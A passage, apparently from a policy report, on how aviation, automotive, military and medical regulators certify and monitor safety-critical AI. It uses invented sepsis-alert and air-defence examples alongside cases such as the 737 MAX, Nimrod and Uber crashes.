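A good process still matters because the hospital depends on the developer to track faults and give notice of updates. A developer with no record of its changes can't tell the hospital whether last year's silent trial tested the current version. A hospital can therefore reasonably prefer a certified supplier when two products perform equally well in its own tests, but a certificate isn't a good reason to skip those tests.

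Before relying on a certificate, the hospital should check that its scope includes the team that makes the alert. The hospital should also ask for the test report on the version it would install, because the certificate does not replace that report.

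## What aviation and road-transport regulators require

Aircraft makers need approval as organisations, but they also have to show that each new design is safe. How much evidence they must provide for a function depends on what would happen if it failed.

### One failure in a billion flight hours

American and European rules for large passenger aircraft grade failures by severity and set a maximum probability for each grade. The grade also determines the assurance level of the software involved:

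| Severity | Typical effect | Maximum probability per flight hour | Software level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion | A |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people on board | 1 in 10 million | B |
| Major | Much heavier workload for the crew, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Minor | Slightly heavier workload | 1 in 1,000 | D |

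The figure of one in a billion per flight hour comes from a rough calculation. Airliners once had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of these accidents. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so they allowed at most one accident from system failures in 10 million hours. They assumed that an aircraft's systems could fail catastrophically in about 100 ways, which left a limit of one in a billion per flight hour for each. Regulators also require that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is.

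Engineers can calculate whether a hardware design meets the target. If two independent computers each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. Nobody can test software for long enough to show such a low failure rate, so the industry standard DO-178C instead requires a certain amount of work, ranging from 26 objectives at level D to 71 at level A.

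Much of the work is tracing every requirement to the code that fulfils it, and all code back to a requirement. At level A, testers must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose the spoilers on the wings may rise only if the wheels are on the ground and the engines are idling. Testers need three cases: one with both conditions true, one with only the wheel condition false, and one with only the engine condition false.

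### The Boeing 737 MAX

The severity grade depends partly on how engineers expect the crew to respond. A wrong assumption about the crew's response contributed to two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people. Boeing had added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high relative to the airflow. In both crashes the sensor was wrong, and MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly.

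Boeing had graded an unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as only Major, because it assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct the problem. According to a 2020 report by the US House transportation committee, federal guidance assumed a response within four seconds. Boeing knew that one of its own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a 2012 simulator session and had considered the result catastrophic. The lower grade allowed Boeing to connect MCAS to a single sensor, which the ban on single failures would have ruled out if Boeing had graded the failure Catastrophic.

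The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US accidents, found that Boeing's simulator tests had not reproduced the sensor failure. The test pilots had to deal only with the unwanted nose-down movement, while the crews who died also had a shaking control column and conflicting warnings about speed and altitude. The army would make the same mistake if it tested its officers with one wrong label and nothing else on the screen that needed their attention.

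After the first crash, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) reminded pilots how to switch off the motor that MCAS used, and let the aircraft keep flying. The agency estimated that the flaw could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if nobody fixed it. The crew in the second crash switched off the motor, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the manual wheel that replaced it.

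Boeing employees did much of the certification work on the FAA's behalf. During development, Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and let it move the tail surface by 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6, but key FAA engineers did not know this. Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its pilots had deceived the agency about the system.

It makes sense to delegate some of this work, because the FAA lacks the staff to do it all and Boeing's engineers know the aircraft best. Letting the developer choose the assumptions without an outside check is more dangerous. A law passed in December 2020 requires the FAA to review assumptions about pilots' behaviour before it delegates approval of critical design features. Similarly, a hospital could let the supplier test the sepsis alert but choose the response time and workload itself.

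### Why code tracing fails for learned models

DO-178C suits machine learning no better than the US military standard does. Suppose a landing aid has to find the runway in a camera image from five kilometres away. In a conventional program, an engineer can point to the lines of code that detect the runway's edges. A neural network's code mostly multiplies and adds, and the same code could recognise cats. It finds runways because of millions of numbers learned from examples, and no engineer can trace one of those numbers to a requirement. Testing the aid on a few images might run every line of code without showing how well it works in fog.

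*ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by SAE International and EUROCAE, identifies this as the gap in current certification. The two standards bodies are writing a joint standard for machine learning in aviation, and their draft relies more on measured performance and control of the data.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls its approach "learning assurance", which the second issue of its AI Concept Paper (2024) defines as planned work to show that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process. Developers also have to show that the model performs well enough on new data and in all foreseeable conditions. For the landing aid, they would specify the weather, airports and camera angles it must handle, then check that the training and test images represent those conditions.

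This evidence is useful, but it falls far short of showing that a system meets the target for catastrophic failures. A landing aid that misreads one approach in 10,000 might seem excellent in a test and still be far too unreliable for pilots to use as their only guide.

### EASA's levels and its limits on learned models

EASA classifies AI by how much authority it has. Level 0 covers software that analyses information without any link to a decision. The higher levels are easiest to understand by imagining the air-defence aid in each, though EASA's rules don't apply to it:

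| Level | Who decides and acts | The identification aid at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person, with the AI's help | It labels aircraft and the officer fires |
| 2 | The AI can act, but a person oversees it fully and can override it at any time | It fires while the officer supervises each engagement |
| 3A | The AI has full authority, and a person monitors it remotely | It fires while someone at headquarters monitors it |
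| 3B | The AI, with no person involved | It fires unsupervised |

EASA's two criteria are authority and how much harm a failure could do, so an advisory system does not count as low-risk just because a pilot makes the decision. EASA (2026), in a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, adds that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough. The paper also sensibly proposes that the AI tools aviation organisations use in their work may need no formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies their outputs, but should be formally qualified if people rely on those outputs without such a check.

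The 2024 guidance limits where developers can use learned models. For aircraft, EASA will initially accept models trained on labelled examples only in components that need level C or below. For models trained without labels, the limit is level D. Developers can often lower the level of a conventional component if an independent one backs it up, but EASA does not allow this inside the AI part.

A similar rule for the army would keep the identification aid out of any battery where a wrong label could lead directly to a shoot-down. That may be too strict for a unit under missile attack, whose crews might make more mistakes without the aid. The rule seems a reasonable starting point in peacetime, when attacks are rare and crews have other ways to identify aircraft.

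The draft joint standard also stops at level C for aircraft, but for air traffic control it would go one level higher than EASA's 2024 guidance. It covers only models that learn from labelled data before deployment and do not change during use. Its first issue leaves out human factors, so a developer could follow the whole standard without testing how pilots respond to wrong outputs. The first ballot drew about 1,800 comments. The committee had hoped to publish by the end of 2025, then by June 2026, and EUROCAE's *WG-114* now gives a target of 31 December 2026.

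### The European rule proposals

On 10 November 2025, EASA published its first regulatory proposal on AI, NPA 2025-07. It responds to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which apply to aviation through EU aviation law. The proposal sets general specifications for trustworthy AI, and a second proposal is meant to connect them to existing aviation rules. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that comments had closed in March and that EASA had not yet published its replies or the second proposal.

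EASA told the trade publication Halldale, for *Navigating the Runway*, that safety-related AI may not keep learning during operations. Developers would retrain it offline and introduce each new version through a documented process. They would also have to monitor its performance in service and keep the training, validation and test data independent of one another. A hospital or army could write all of these conditions into its contracts now.

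The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that "black box" systems are unsuitable for such work and that people must make every decision. Applied strictly, this would exclude most neural networks. EASA accepts that developers may not always be able to open the black box and wants them to reduce the remaining risk by other means. The pilots have an interest in keeping their authority, but they also warn that a system outside its operating conditions may give a made-up answer without alerting the crew, which evaluators can test for.

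In June 2026, EASA also released a proposed third issue of the Concept Paper. According to EASA (2026), it extends the guidance to Level 3 and to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. The head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez told Halldale that EASA expects no Level 2 or 3A approvals before 2035.

### Faults, missing abilities and safety cases in cars

Car makers can't assume that a trained crew will respond to a failure, so ISO 26262, the international standard for faults in vehicle electronics, grades a hazard partly by how many ordinary drivers could avoid harm. Engineers score severity from 1 to 3, exposure (how often the driving situation arises) from 1 to 4, and controllability from 1 to 3, where 3 is the hardest to control. Adding the three scores gives the same result as the standard's table. A total of 10 gives level D, the strictest, while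 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A.

Suppose a fault turns the steering sharply at motorway speed. Severity and exposure both get the highest score, and so does controllability if fewer than 90% of drivers could avoid harm. The total is 10, which means level D. If at least 99% of drivers could avoid harm, controllability would score 1 and the fault would fall to level B. That lower level depends on a driver being able to respond, so it cannot be justified this way for a car with no driver.

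Unlike the military standard, these percentages make the value of a human safeguard testable, but proving them takes more people than engineers might expect. The road-vehicle standard's guidance treats a test in which all 20 drivers cope as a basic indication of controllability. By the same calculation used for error-free radar tracks, that result shows with 95% confidence only that at least 86% of drivers would cope. Showing the same for 99% would take about 300 drivers with no failures.

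ISO 21448 covers harm that can occur even when nothing has malfunctioned. A camera and its software may work exactly as designed, for example, but fail to recognise a person carrying a large sheet of plywood. The identification aid's mistakes when two tracks cross are of the same kind. Under the standard, developers look for conditions that could cause such errors, test the ones they know about, and search for others through simulation and driving. They also consider foreseeable misuse.

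UL 4600, a US standard for automated vehicles and other autonomous products, requires a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. It lists many topics for developers to address, from sensor cleaning to passenger behaviour, and requires an independent assessment. Developers must also monitor whether the assumptions in the safety case hold in service. If a developer assumes that a car will encounter an unrecognised object once in a million miles, and the fleet encounters one every 10,000, the developer has to revise the safety case even if nobody has crashed.

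UL 4600 does not set a maximum crash rate. This lets it cover very different vehicles, but it also leaves the developer and assessor to decide what counts as acceptable.

### The British and UN rules

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to write safety principles that aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, which is a stricter standard than matching the average driver. If drunk, tired and reckless drivers did 20% of the driving and caused 60% of the crashes, the other drivers would crash at half the average rate. A car that crashed 40% less than average would still be less safe than those drivers. A hospital could likewise compare its alert with nurses who have enough time and training, instead of with the average nurse on an understaffed ward.

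The Act requires every authorised vehicle to have a company responsible for how it drives. It also makes it a crime, in some circumstances, to withhold safety information or give false information. The Act provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to reduce future risk rather than assign blame. In June 2025, the government said it planned to bring the full Act into force in the second half of 2027.

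The UN regulation on automated lane keeping originally covered speeds up to 60 km/h and now covers speeds up to 130 km/h. The UN's vehicle-rules forum scheduled a vote for June 2026 on a much broader regulation for automated driving systems, which could take effect in early 2027 if adopted on time. Under the draft, a manufacturer would have to pass an audit of its safety management, present a safety case, pass track and road tests, and report how its vehicles perform in service. Requiring all of these makes sense because each can reveal problems that the others miss.

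### What the driverless crash data show

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, has driven enough miles to be compared with human drivers. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*, using 56.7 million miles driven without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin up to January 2025. They compared Waymo with human drivers in the same areas, excluding motorways.

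Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries (95% confidence interval 39% to 99%). They also had 92% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians and 96% fewer between vehicles at junctions. Even a 39% reduction in crashes with serious or fatal injuries would be a large improvement.

The researchers work for Waymo, so outside replication matters. Police reports miss some human crashes, and the researchers had to estimate how many minor-injury crashes went unreported. Waymo's cars were fairly new, while the human drivers used vehicles of all ages, so better brakes and maintenance may explain part of the gap. The results do not apply to snow, motorways or another company's cars.

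They also can't establish how often the cars kill people, because the fleet had driven only 56.7 million miles, about a fifth of the 275 million mentioned earlier. At the average US death rate used in that calculation, drivers would have a better than even chance of covering that distance without a death.

A low crash rate can also hide dangerous behaviour. Austin's school district counted at least 19 occasions in the 2025 school year when Waymo cars illegally passed a stopped school bus, some of them after a software update meant to fix the problem. These violations show that the cars were unsafe in that situation, even if none caused a crash. Evaluators therefore need to count broken rules and near misses as well as injuries.

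### What hospitals and armed forces can copy

Reporting near misses is probably the easiest practice to copy. Since 1976, US pilots, air traffic controllers and others have been able to report mistakes confidentially to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the lessons. NASA cannot punish them, and the FAA generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report promptly. If the identification aid produces two false "hostile" labels a year and officers catch nine in ten, the battery will wrongly fire about once in five years. It will also have almost two near misses a year to learn from, provided officers feel safe reporting them.

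Companies may have more to lose from reporting. In October 2023, a car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her in front of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi hit her, stopped, then dragged her about six metres while pulling over. Cruise left the dragging out of its initial reports to the federal regulator and later paid fines. A hospital should therefore keep its own logs of what the alert displayed, because the supplier's account may be unreliable.

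Independent investigation is also worth copying. The NTSB does not certify aircraft, so it could criticise the FAA's assumptions about pilots as well as Boeing's. England has had a separate body for healthcare safety investigations since 2023. An army may have to keep its findings secret, but it can still appoint investigators from outside the battery's chain of command and the programme that bought the aid.

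Aircraft and driverless taxis also have explicit operating conditions. A flight manual sets limits on speed and crosswind, and a driverless taxi operates only in an approved area and stops when it can't continue safely. The sepsis alert could similarly switch off for patients without a recent blood result and prompt the nurse to score them by hand.

Hospitals and armies can't easily accumulate so many comparable hours. Fifty batteries that each tracked 2,000 civilian aircraft a year could collect 300,000 tracks in three years. If there were no errors, that would be enough to support a limit of 1 false label in 100,000. But all the batteries would need the same radar, the same software and similar traffic throughout, and few armies could go three years without an update. Hospitals have more cases, but their patients, records and thresholds differ.

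Civil transport also involves more cooperation than combat. Airliners broadcast their identity, pilots follow controllers' instructions, and most drivers try to avoid a collision. Patients don't try to fool the sepsis alert either. But an attacker will try to fool the identification aid, so even years of correct labels on airliners would be almost no evidence of how many attackers it would miss.

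## Deciding whether to deploy, and when to evaluate again

After testing, someone has to decide whether the results justify turning the sepsis alert on. A safety case connects the results to that decision. UL 4600 requires one for automated vehicles, and British military aircraft have needed one since 2002. The *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, from the Military Aviation Authority, which regulates British military flying, divides a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim, so readers don't have to guess why a test report matters.

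### A safety case for the sepsis alert

The top claim has to specify the use, because nobody can show that a system is safe everywhere. For the invented hospital, it could be: "For adults on our 20 general wards, version 3 of the alert is safer than having nurses score patients by hand every four hours." Four sub-claims support it, with invented results:

| Sub-claim | Argument | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
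| **Detection:** the alert catches more than 75% of sepsis cases | Nurses scoring by hand find 60% | It caught 448 of 560 cases in a silent trial (80%, with a 95% confidence interval of 76% to 83%) |
| **Alarm burden:** nurses have time for the alarms | Time spent on alarms is time away from other patients | At ten minutes each, 2,700 alarms a year take 450 hours, and the hospital has funded 500 |
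| **Users:** on every shift, nurses examine at least 95% of flagged patients within 30 minutes | A warning helps only if someone acts on it | During six months of supervised use on four wards, nurses examined 257 of 270 flagged patients in time (95%) |
| **Fallback:** nurses start scoring by hand within an hour if the alert stops | Otherwise nobody is looking for sepsis during a breakdown | Staff did so in all ten unannounced drills |

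The third sub-claim fails once a reviewer separates the results by shift. Nurses examined 209 of 210 flagged patients in time during the day, but only 48 of 60 at night. The confidence interval for nights runs from 68% to 88%, so chance is unlikely to explain the shortfall.

This undermines the top claim too. At night, the alert flags 80% of sepsis cases and nurses examine 80% of those in time, so the alert leads to a prompt examination for 64% of patients with sepsis. That is only slightly more than the 60% that nurses find by hand, and the alert also produces false alarms.

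### Four possible decisions

The hospital can respond to a safety case in four ways:

- **Approve** the alert if every sub-claim survives a serious attempt to disprove it.
- **Approve with limits** if a sub-claim fails only in conditions that staff can recognise and exclude.
- **Extend the trial** if the evidence is too thin to settle a sub-claim and more cases would settle it.
- **Refuse** if a sub-claim fails and neither limits nor a practical fix would rescue it.

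Here the hospital should approve the alert for daytime use and keep scoring by hand at night. It could also extend the trial on two wards with an extra night nurse, to find out whether staffing is the cause. The software should hide the alert at night on all the other wards, because staff can easily forget a limit that exists only in a policy document.

If the hospital had run only four drills of the fallback, all successful, instead of ten, it would do better to extend the trial. With four successes out of four, it could be 95% confident only that staff would respond in time in at least 47% of breakdowns. Ten out of ten raises that figure only to 74%, so the hospital should keep running drills after approval.

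### Who should decide

Neither the developer, who wants to sell the alert, nor a project manager who has promised a January launch should run the evaluation or choose who does. The evaluators should report to the hospital's governance committee, and their pay and future work shouldn't depend on a favourable result. The committee can then make a recommendation to a named executive, such as the medical director, with the power to refuse the alert and to pay for the extra night nurse.

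Everyone who signs the safety case should also know what their signature means. A UK government procedure for military safety cases distinguishes three meanings. Someone who "agrees" confirms that, as far as they know, the document fairly represents the situation. Someone who "endorses" it confirms that it meets policy and good practice, and someone who "authorises" it accepts responsibility. Without such distinctions, everyone who signs a hospital's safety case could assume that someone else has accepted the risk.

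US defence programmes under MIL-STD-882E need a more senior signature for a higher residual risk, which is the risk that remains after all safeguards are in place. NDIA (2015), a defence industry association, quotes the Pentagon policy that assigned the authority:

| Residual risk | Who accepts it |
|---|---|
| Low or Medium | The programme manager |
| Serious | An official at the level of programme executive officer, who oversees a group of programmes |
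| High | The component acquisition executive, the top buying official of the service |

The users' representative must also formally agree before anyone accepts a Serious or High risk, according to the standard, as quoted in AcqNotes' *Element 7 Accept Risk and Document*. If experience after fielding shows that a risk is higher or lower than people thought, someone must accept the revised risk.

The rule is sensible, because a senior official can delay a programme more easily than a manager whose career depends on its schedule. But it also gives that manager a reason to grade a hazard Medium, which he or she can accept without asking anyone. Someone outside the programme should therefore check the grade before anybody signs. Senior officials may also know little about radar, so the users' representative should see the full test results, not just a summary.

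### The Nimrod and safety on paper

The main criticism of safety cases is that people write them to get approval rather than to find dangers. The best-known example is the Nimrod, a British surveillance aircraft. On 2 September 2006, one caught fire over Afghanistan when fuel met a hot pipe, killing all 14 people on board. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, found that a competent safety case would have exposed the danger and prevented the loss. The actual safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

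The Military Aviation Authority's manual lists some of the errors in the Nimrod safety case. The safety case claimed that the area where the fire started had equipment to detect and suppress fires, but it had none. It also claimed that the hot pipe was in use only while the engines started, although crews routinely used it in flight. It put the chance of a leak from a fuel coupling at one in a million flying hours, but by 2006 the operational aircraft were having about one leak a fortnight. Any of the people who flew or repaired Nimrods could have corrected these claims, but few of them knew the safety case existed.

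BAE Systems, the contractor for the Nimrod safety case, left 40% of the hazards open, including the one that destroyed RAF Nimrod XV230. The independent adviser, QinetiQ, signed off the work without reading any of BAE's reports, according to the review's executive summary, reprinted in *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. The people involved assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork.

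Haddon-Cave calls this "paper safety" in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017). He still considers safety cases "invaluable" if people use them properly. His review recommended keeping them short, writing them in-house with the people who operate and maintain the equipment, and renaming them "risk cases" so that nobody would start by assuming the equipment was safe. The government accepted 80 of the review's 84 recommendations but rejected the new name, according to the Military Aviation Authority's *5 Years On from Haddon-Cave* (2014).

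Independent challenge is the best reply to the criticism, but independence alone is not enough, since the Nimrod had an independent adviser. A reviewer also needs the skill to criticise the case, access to the raw data, and an explicit instruction to look for counter-evidence. For each sub-claim about the sepsis alert, the reviewer should work out which result would disprove it and then look for that result. This would lead the reviewer to examine the night shifts separately from the day shifts.

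The hospital can also test the reviewer. Suppose a colleague plants five errors in a draft of the safety case, and the reviewer finds three of them along with six real errors. If real errors are as easy to find as planted ones, the draft had about ten real errors, four of which remain. The estimate is rough with so few errors, but a reviewer who finds none of the five hasn't read the draft carefully. The colleague must remove any remaining planted errors before anyone signs.

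### Treating delay as a risk

Independent challenge takes time, and the Pentagon is trying to shorten approvals for weapons and other equipment used against drones. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memorandum on 28 September 2026 that requires officials to treat delay as an operational risk. ExecutiveGov describes its main rules:

- Commanders must weigh the risk of waiting against the risk of using the equipment.
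- An official who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to the task force that coordinates the Pentagon's work against drones.
- If an official doesn't respond within 30 days, the person who made the request must notify Hegseth's office.
- Officials must use relevant approvals and test results from other parts of the government.
- If tests suggest that the risk is low or manageable, officials will grant interim, conditional or time-limited approval while others finish the paperwork.

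In *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*, Vincent (2026) quotes Hegseth as writing, "The Department will take down barriers so our warfighters can take down drones." Vincent reports that a corrected version of the directive, dated 5 November, tells officials to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction". The correction mainly changed which lawyers handle the legal reviews.

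The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Immediate Attention Required to Protect DoD Covered Assets Against Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2026) found over 20 Pentagon documents on using counter-drone equipment in the United States, some of which contradicted one another. A base commander who can't tell which rule applies may do nothing while a drone flies overhead. Waiting can also lead to deaths, as the earlier calculation for the sepsis alert showed, so an evaluator needs to consider the harm from delay as well as the harm the system could do.

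The memo makes refusing harder than approving, which is dangerous. An official who refuses has to sign an explanation, and one who takes too long gets reported to Hegseth's office. Approvals should require an equally detailed record, including which evidence the official relied on and what that evidence didn't cover. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) had raised a similar concern in June about plans to update the directive on autonomous weapons quickly. He asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if a revision shortened testing or limited human judgement.

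Interim approvals also need an expiry date, as do agency waivers and the urgent-need waiver for autonomous weapons. An interim period without incident may be weak evidence. In 90 days, the invented air-defence battery sees about 490 civilian aircraft. If the identification aid labels none of them "hostile", its error rate could still be as high as 0.6%, six times the limit of 1 in 1,000. The army should therefore require new evidence before making the approval permanent.

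### When old evidence still applies

Once a weapon has passed a safety review, the memo bars the armed services from reviewing the "same system, configuration and use case" again unless a material change has introduced a new risk. That wording comes from the Pentagon's press release, reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. According to the release, the memo doesn't authorise anyone to break the law or compromise safety.

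An earlier test result can be reused when the new conditions can't affect it. If one base has measured the distance within which a laser can damage someone's eyes, another base with the same laser, settings and surroundings doesn't need to measure it again. Repeating the test would take time and money that could go into testing something new.

Reuse is unsound when "the same use" covers different surroundings or people. The identification aid illustrates the problem, although the memo doesn't cover it because the aid isn't for small drones. Suppose a remote battery sees 200 civilian aircraft a year and the aid labels one in 1,000 of them "hostile", or one every five years. If the army moves the battery next to an airport with 50,000 flights a year, it will get 50 false labels a year, even with the same system, settings and crew. The decision to accept the risk is then no longer valid, even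 though the measured error rate may be. According to a 2012 presentation published by NDIA, Pentagon policy treats a risk acceptance as valid only for a given configuration, set of operating parameters and environment.

An incident in Texas shows why the users matter as well. The Cipher Brief's *Defending the Homeland* recounts that in February 2026, border officers at Fort Bliss used a laser borrowed from the Pentagon to shoot down party balloons that they mistook for drug-cartel drones. Nobody had coordinated the operation with the Federal Aviation Administration, which temporarily closed the airspace around El Paso's airport. Evidence that the laser could hit a target safely would not have shown whether these officers could identify a target or knew whom to notify before firing.

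The person who wants the equipment shouldn't decide whether a change matters. A commander could instead submit a one-page comparison of the old and new uses, covering the users, surroundings, targets, software version and fallback. An outside reviewer could check it in a day and limit any new testing to the differences.

### What should trigger a new evaluation

A safety case also helps after deployment, because its sub-claims show which evidence a change affects. For example, a new alarm sound affects how nurses respond but not how many cases the model catches, so the hospital would need to repeat only the tests of nurses' responses.

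| Change | Example | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The developer retrains the sepsis alert | Tests on stored data and a silent trial |
| Site | A second hospital installs the alert | Threshold setting, a silent trial and a test with that hospital's nurses |
| User group | Agency nurses start covering night shifts | Training and the planted-error test |
| Threat | Hostile pilots learn to imitate an airliner's transponder code | The attempt to fool the identification aid, then the test of crews |
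| Results | The alert catches fewer cases for no obvious reason | A search for the cause, then whichever tests it affects |

A hospital's patients can change, just as an enemy can. During an epidemic of a new virus, many patients might have fevers and fast breathing without the kind of infection the alert was trained to recognise. The hospital would then need to test the alert again, even though nobody had changed the software.

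Some updates are too small to justify a full silent trial, but small losses can add up, as they can in a chain of 510(k) devices. The hospital should therefore compare each update with the version it originally approved, not just the previous one.

### Changes that the FDA approves in advance

Medical software may improve every year, and a new application to the FDA for each significant change would take time. A predetermined change control plan lets a developer get approval for planned changes in advance. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) explains how to write one for AI devices. For the sepsis alert, it would work like this:

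1. The developer describes the specific changes it plans, such as retraining the model once a year on recent patients.
2. It writes a protocol for developing, testing and releasing each change. For example, the new version might have to show a sensitivity above 75%, with 95% confidence, on 560 new cases from hospitals whose records played no part in the training.
3. It assesses the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together.
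4. The FDA reviews the plan as part of the application to sell the device.
5. The developer makes the change and runs the tests. If the new version passes, the developer can release it without another application and tell users what has changed. If it fails, the developer keeps the old version.

The FDA guidance also covers when a change still needs a new application (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). Ruling sepsis out would be a new intended use for the sepsis alert, so the developer couldn't introduce it through a plan for yearly retraining.

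A plan is much better than letting a developer decide after each update whether the results are good enough, because it sets the pass mark in advance. But it doesn't show that the new version works at a particular hospital. For example, a retrained model might give most patients slightly higher scores, so the old threshold would produce more alarms. The hospital should run the new version silently beside the old one and choose the threshold again before switching.

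The procedure works less well for a product built on another company's language model, like the hospital's chatbot. The chatbot's developer can't plan for changes that the supplier makes without notice, and can't keep using a version that the supplier withdraws. Suppose the supplier gives 60 days' notice and a new evaluation takes six months. The hospital must then either switch the chatbot off for about four months or use a version nobody has evaluated.

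Before buying, the hospital should therefore require a contract that fixes the model version and obliges the supplier to announce its withdrawal early enough to complete a new evaluation. If no supplier will agree, the hospital should use the chatbot only where it could manage without the chatbot for four months. The developer can also run the same few hundred test conversations every night to look for unannounced changes. A sudden rise in dangerous answers would be a reason to switch the chatbot off, but steady results wouldn't prove that the model hadn't changed.

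### A stop rule for the sepsis alert

The hospital also needs to decide in advance which results would make it stop using the alert. In an average month, about 83 patients on the general wards develop sepsis, and the alert should catch about 66 of them. It should also raise about 158 false alarms. To count missed cases, doctors would have to review the records of patients treated for serious infections and a random sample of the others. The committee could then adopt these rules:

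| Result | Action |
|---|---|
| The alert catches fewer than 72% of cases in one month | Look for the cause within a week |
| It catches fewer than 72% over three months | Score every patient by hand as well |
| It catches fewer than 60% in one month | Switch it off |
| It raises more than 190 false alarms in one month | Look for the cause within a week |
| Nurses examine fewer than 90% of flagged patients in time for two months running | Limit the alert to shifts that meet the 95% target |
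| Blood results stop arriving for an hour | The alert switches itself off and tells nurses to score by hand |
| A wrong output contributes to a death or serious injury, and existing safeguards wouldn't prevent a repeat | Switch it off |

The first rule calls for an investigation rather than a shutdown because chance alone can produce a bad month. If the alert's true sensitivity were still 80%, its measured sensitivity would fall below 72% in about one month in 30. If its true sensitivity had dropped to 65%, that would happen in about 90% of months. Over three months, with about 250 cases, measured sensitivity would fall below 72% only about one time in 1,000 if true sensitivity were 80%, but 99% of the time if it were 65%. By then, however, an alert with 65% sensitivity would have missed nearly 40 more patients than expected, so the hospital shouldn't wait for three months of data before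 looking for a fault.

The shutdown limit is 60% because that is the share of cases nurses find by hand. Switching the alert off while it still caught 70% of cases would leave patients worse off, unless its performance had dropped because of a fault that might suddenly get worse. A hospital whose nurses found 75% of cases by hand would need a much higher limit.

A rise in false alarms can be harder to interpret. If a nurse responds to a correct warning and early treatment prevents sepsis, the records will show a false alarm. The hospital should therefore have doctors review a sample of these cases before it attributes the rise to the model.

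Any senior nurse on duty should be able to switch the alert off without asking permission, but only the committee should be able to turn it back on. If a simple data fault caused the problem, such as a laboratory reporting results in new units, engineers can correct it and check the alert on stored records and a few days of live data. If the developer had to retrain the model, the hospital needs another silent trial. A trial of 560 cases would take about seven months, during which nurses would have to score patients by hand.

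## Keeping human decision-makers accountable

Accountability is the duty of an identified person or body to explain a decision and bear its consequences. It differs from causing a harm and from being legally liable for it. Suppose a technician in the hospital's laboratory installs a machine that reports results in new units, and the sepsis alert then misses a patient, who dies. The technician helped to cause the death, but she shouldn't be held accountable for it if nobody had told her that the alert used those results. The manager who approved the machine without checking which systems depended on it should be held accountable. The developer may have to pay damages, because some laws make the maker of a defective product liable even if nobody there was careless.

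### When it is fair to hold someone answerable

A hospital or army can't make someone answerable just by naming them as the decision-maker. The person also needs the means to decide:

| Condition | How it could fail for the nurse | How it could fail for the officer |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the system's limits | Nobody has told her that the alert is unreliable when readings are old | Nobody has told him that the aid confuses crossing tracks |
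| Time | Two other patients need her urgently | The label changes to "hostile" with five seconds left |
| Independent information | The patient is away having a scan, so she can see only the score | The aid has already used the transponder code and flight plan |
| Authority to refuse | Hospital policy requires antibiotics after every warning | Standing orders require him to fire on every "hostile" label |
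| No penalty for refusing | Her manager ranks nurses by how many warnings they dismiss | The last officer who held fire lost his command |

If a condition fails, the person who could have fixed it should answer for the result. For example, if a nurse has no time to investigate a warning because her manager gave her too many patients, the manager should answer for the result. The nurse is at fault if she caused the failure herself, for instance by skipping her training.

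A refusal can carry "no penalty" and still be questioned. An officer who holds fire and lets a bomber through should have to explain why. But if the decision was reasonable on the information he had, he shouldn't face worse consequences than he would for an equally reasonable decision to fire.

### The Uber and Tesla crashes

In March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a dark road. The car was driving itself, with an operator, Rafaela Vasquez, behind the wheel to take over. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's 2019 report, the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept reclassifying her, each time discarding the record of her movement. Its designers had not accounted for pedestrians outside crossings. When the software finally recognised the emergency, it waited a second before braking,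 a delay Uber had added because of false alarms. Uber had also disabled the car's built-in emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving.

Vasquez was streaming a television programme on her phone and looked up about a second before the impact. Tempe police concluded that she could have avoided the crash if she had been watching the road. The safety board named her inattention as the probable cause, but also criticised Uber's risk assessment, its supervision of operators and its failure to deal with their complacency. Uber had earlier reduced the crew in each car from two people to one.

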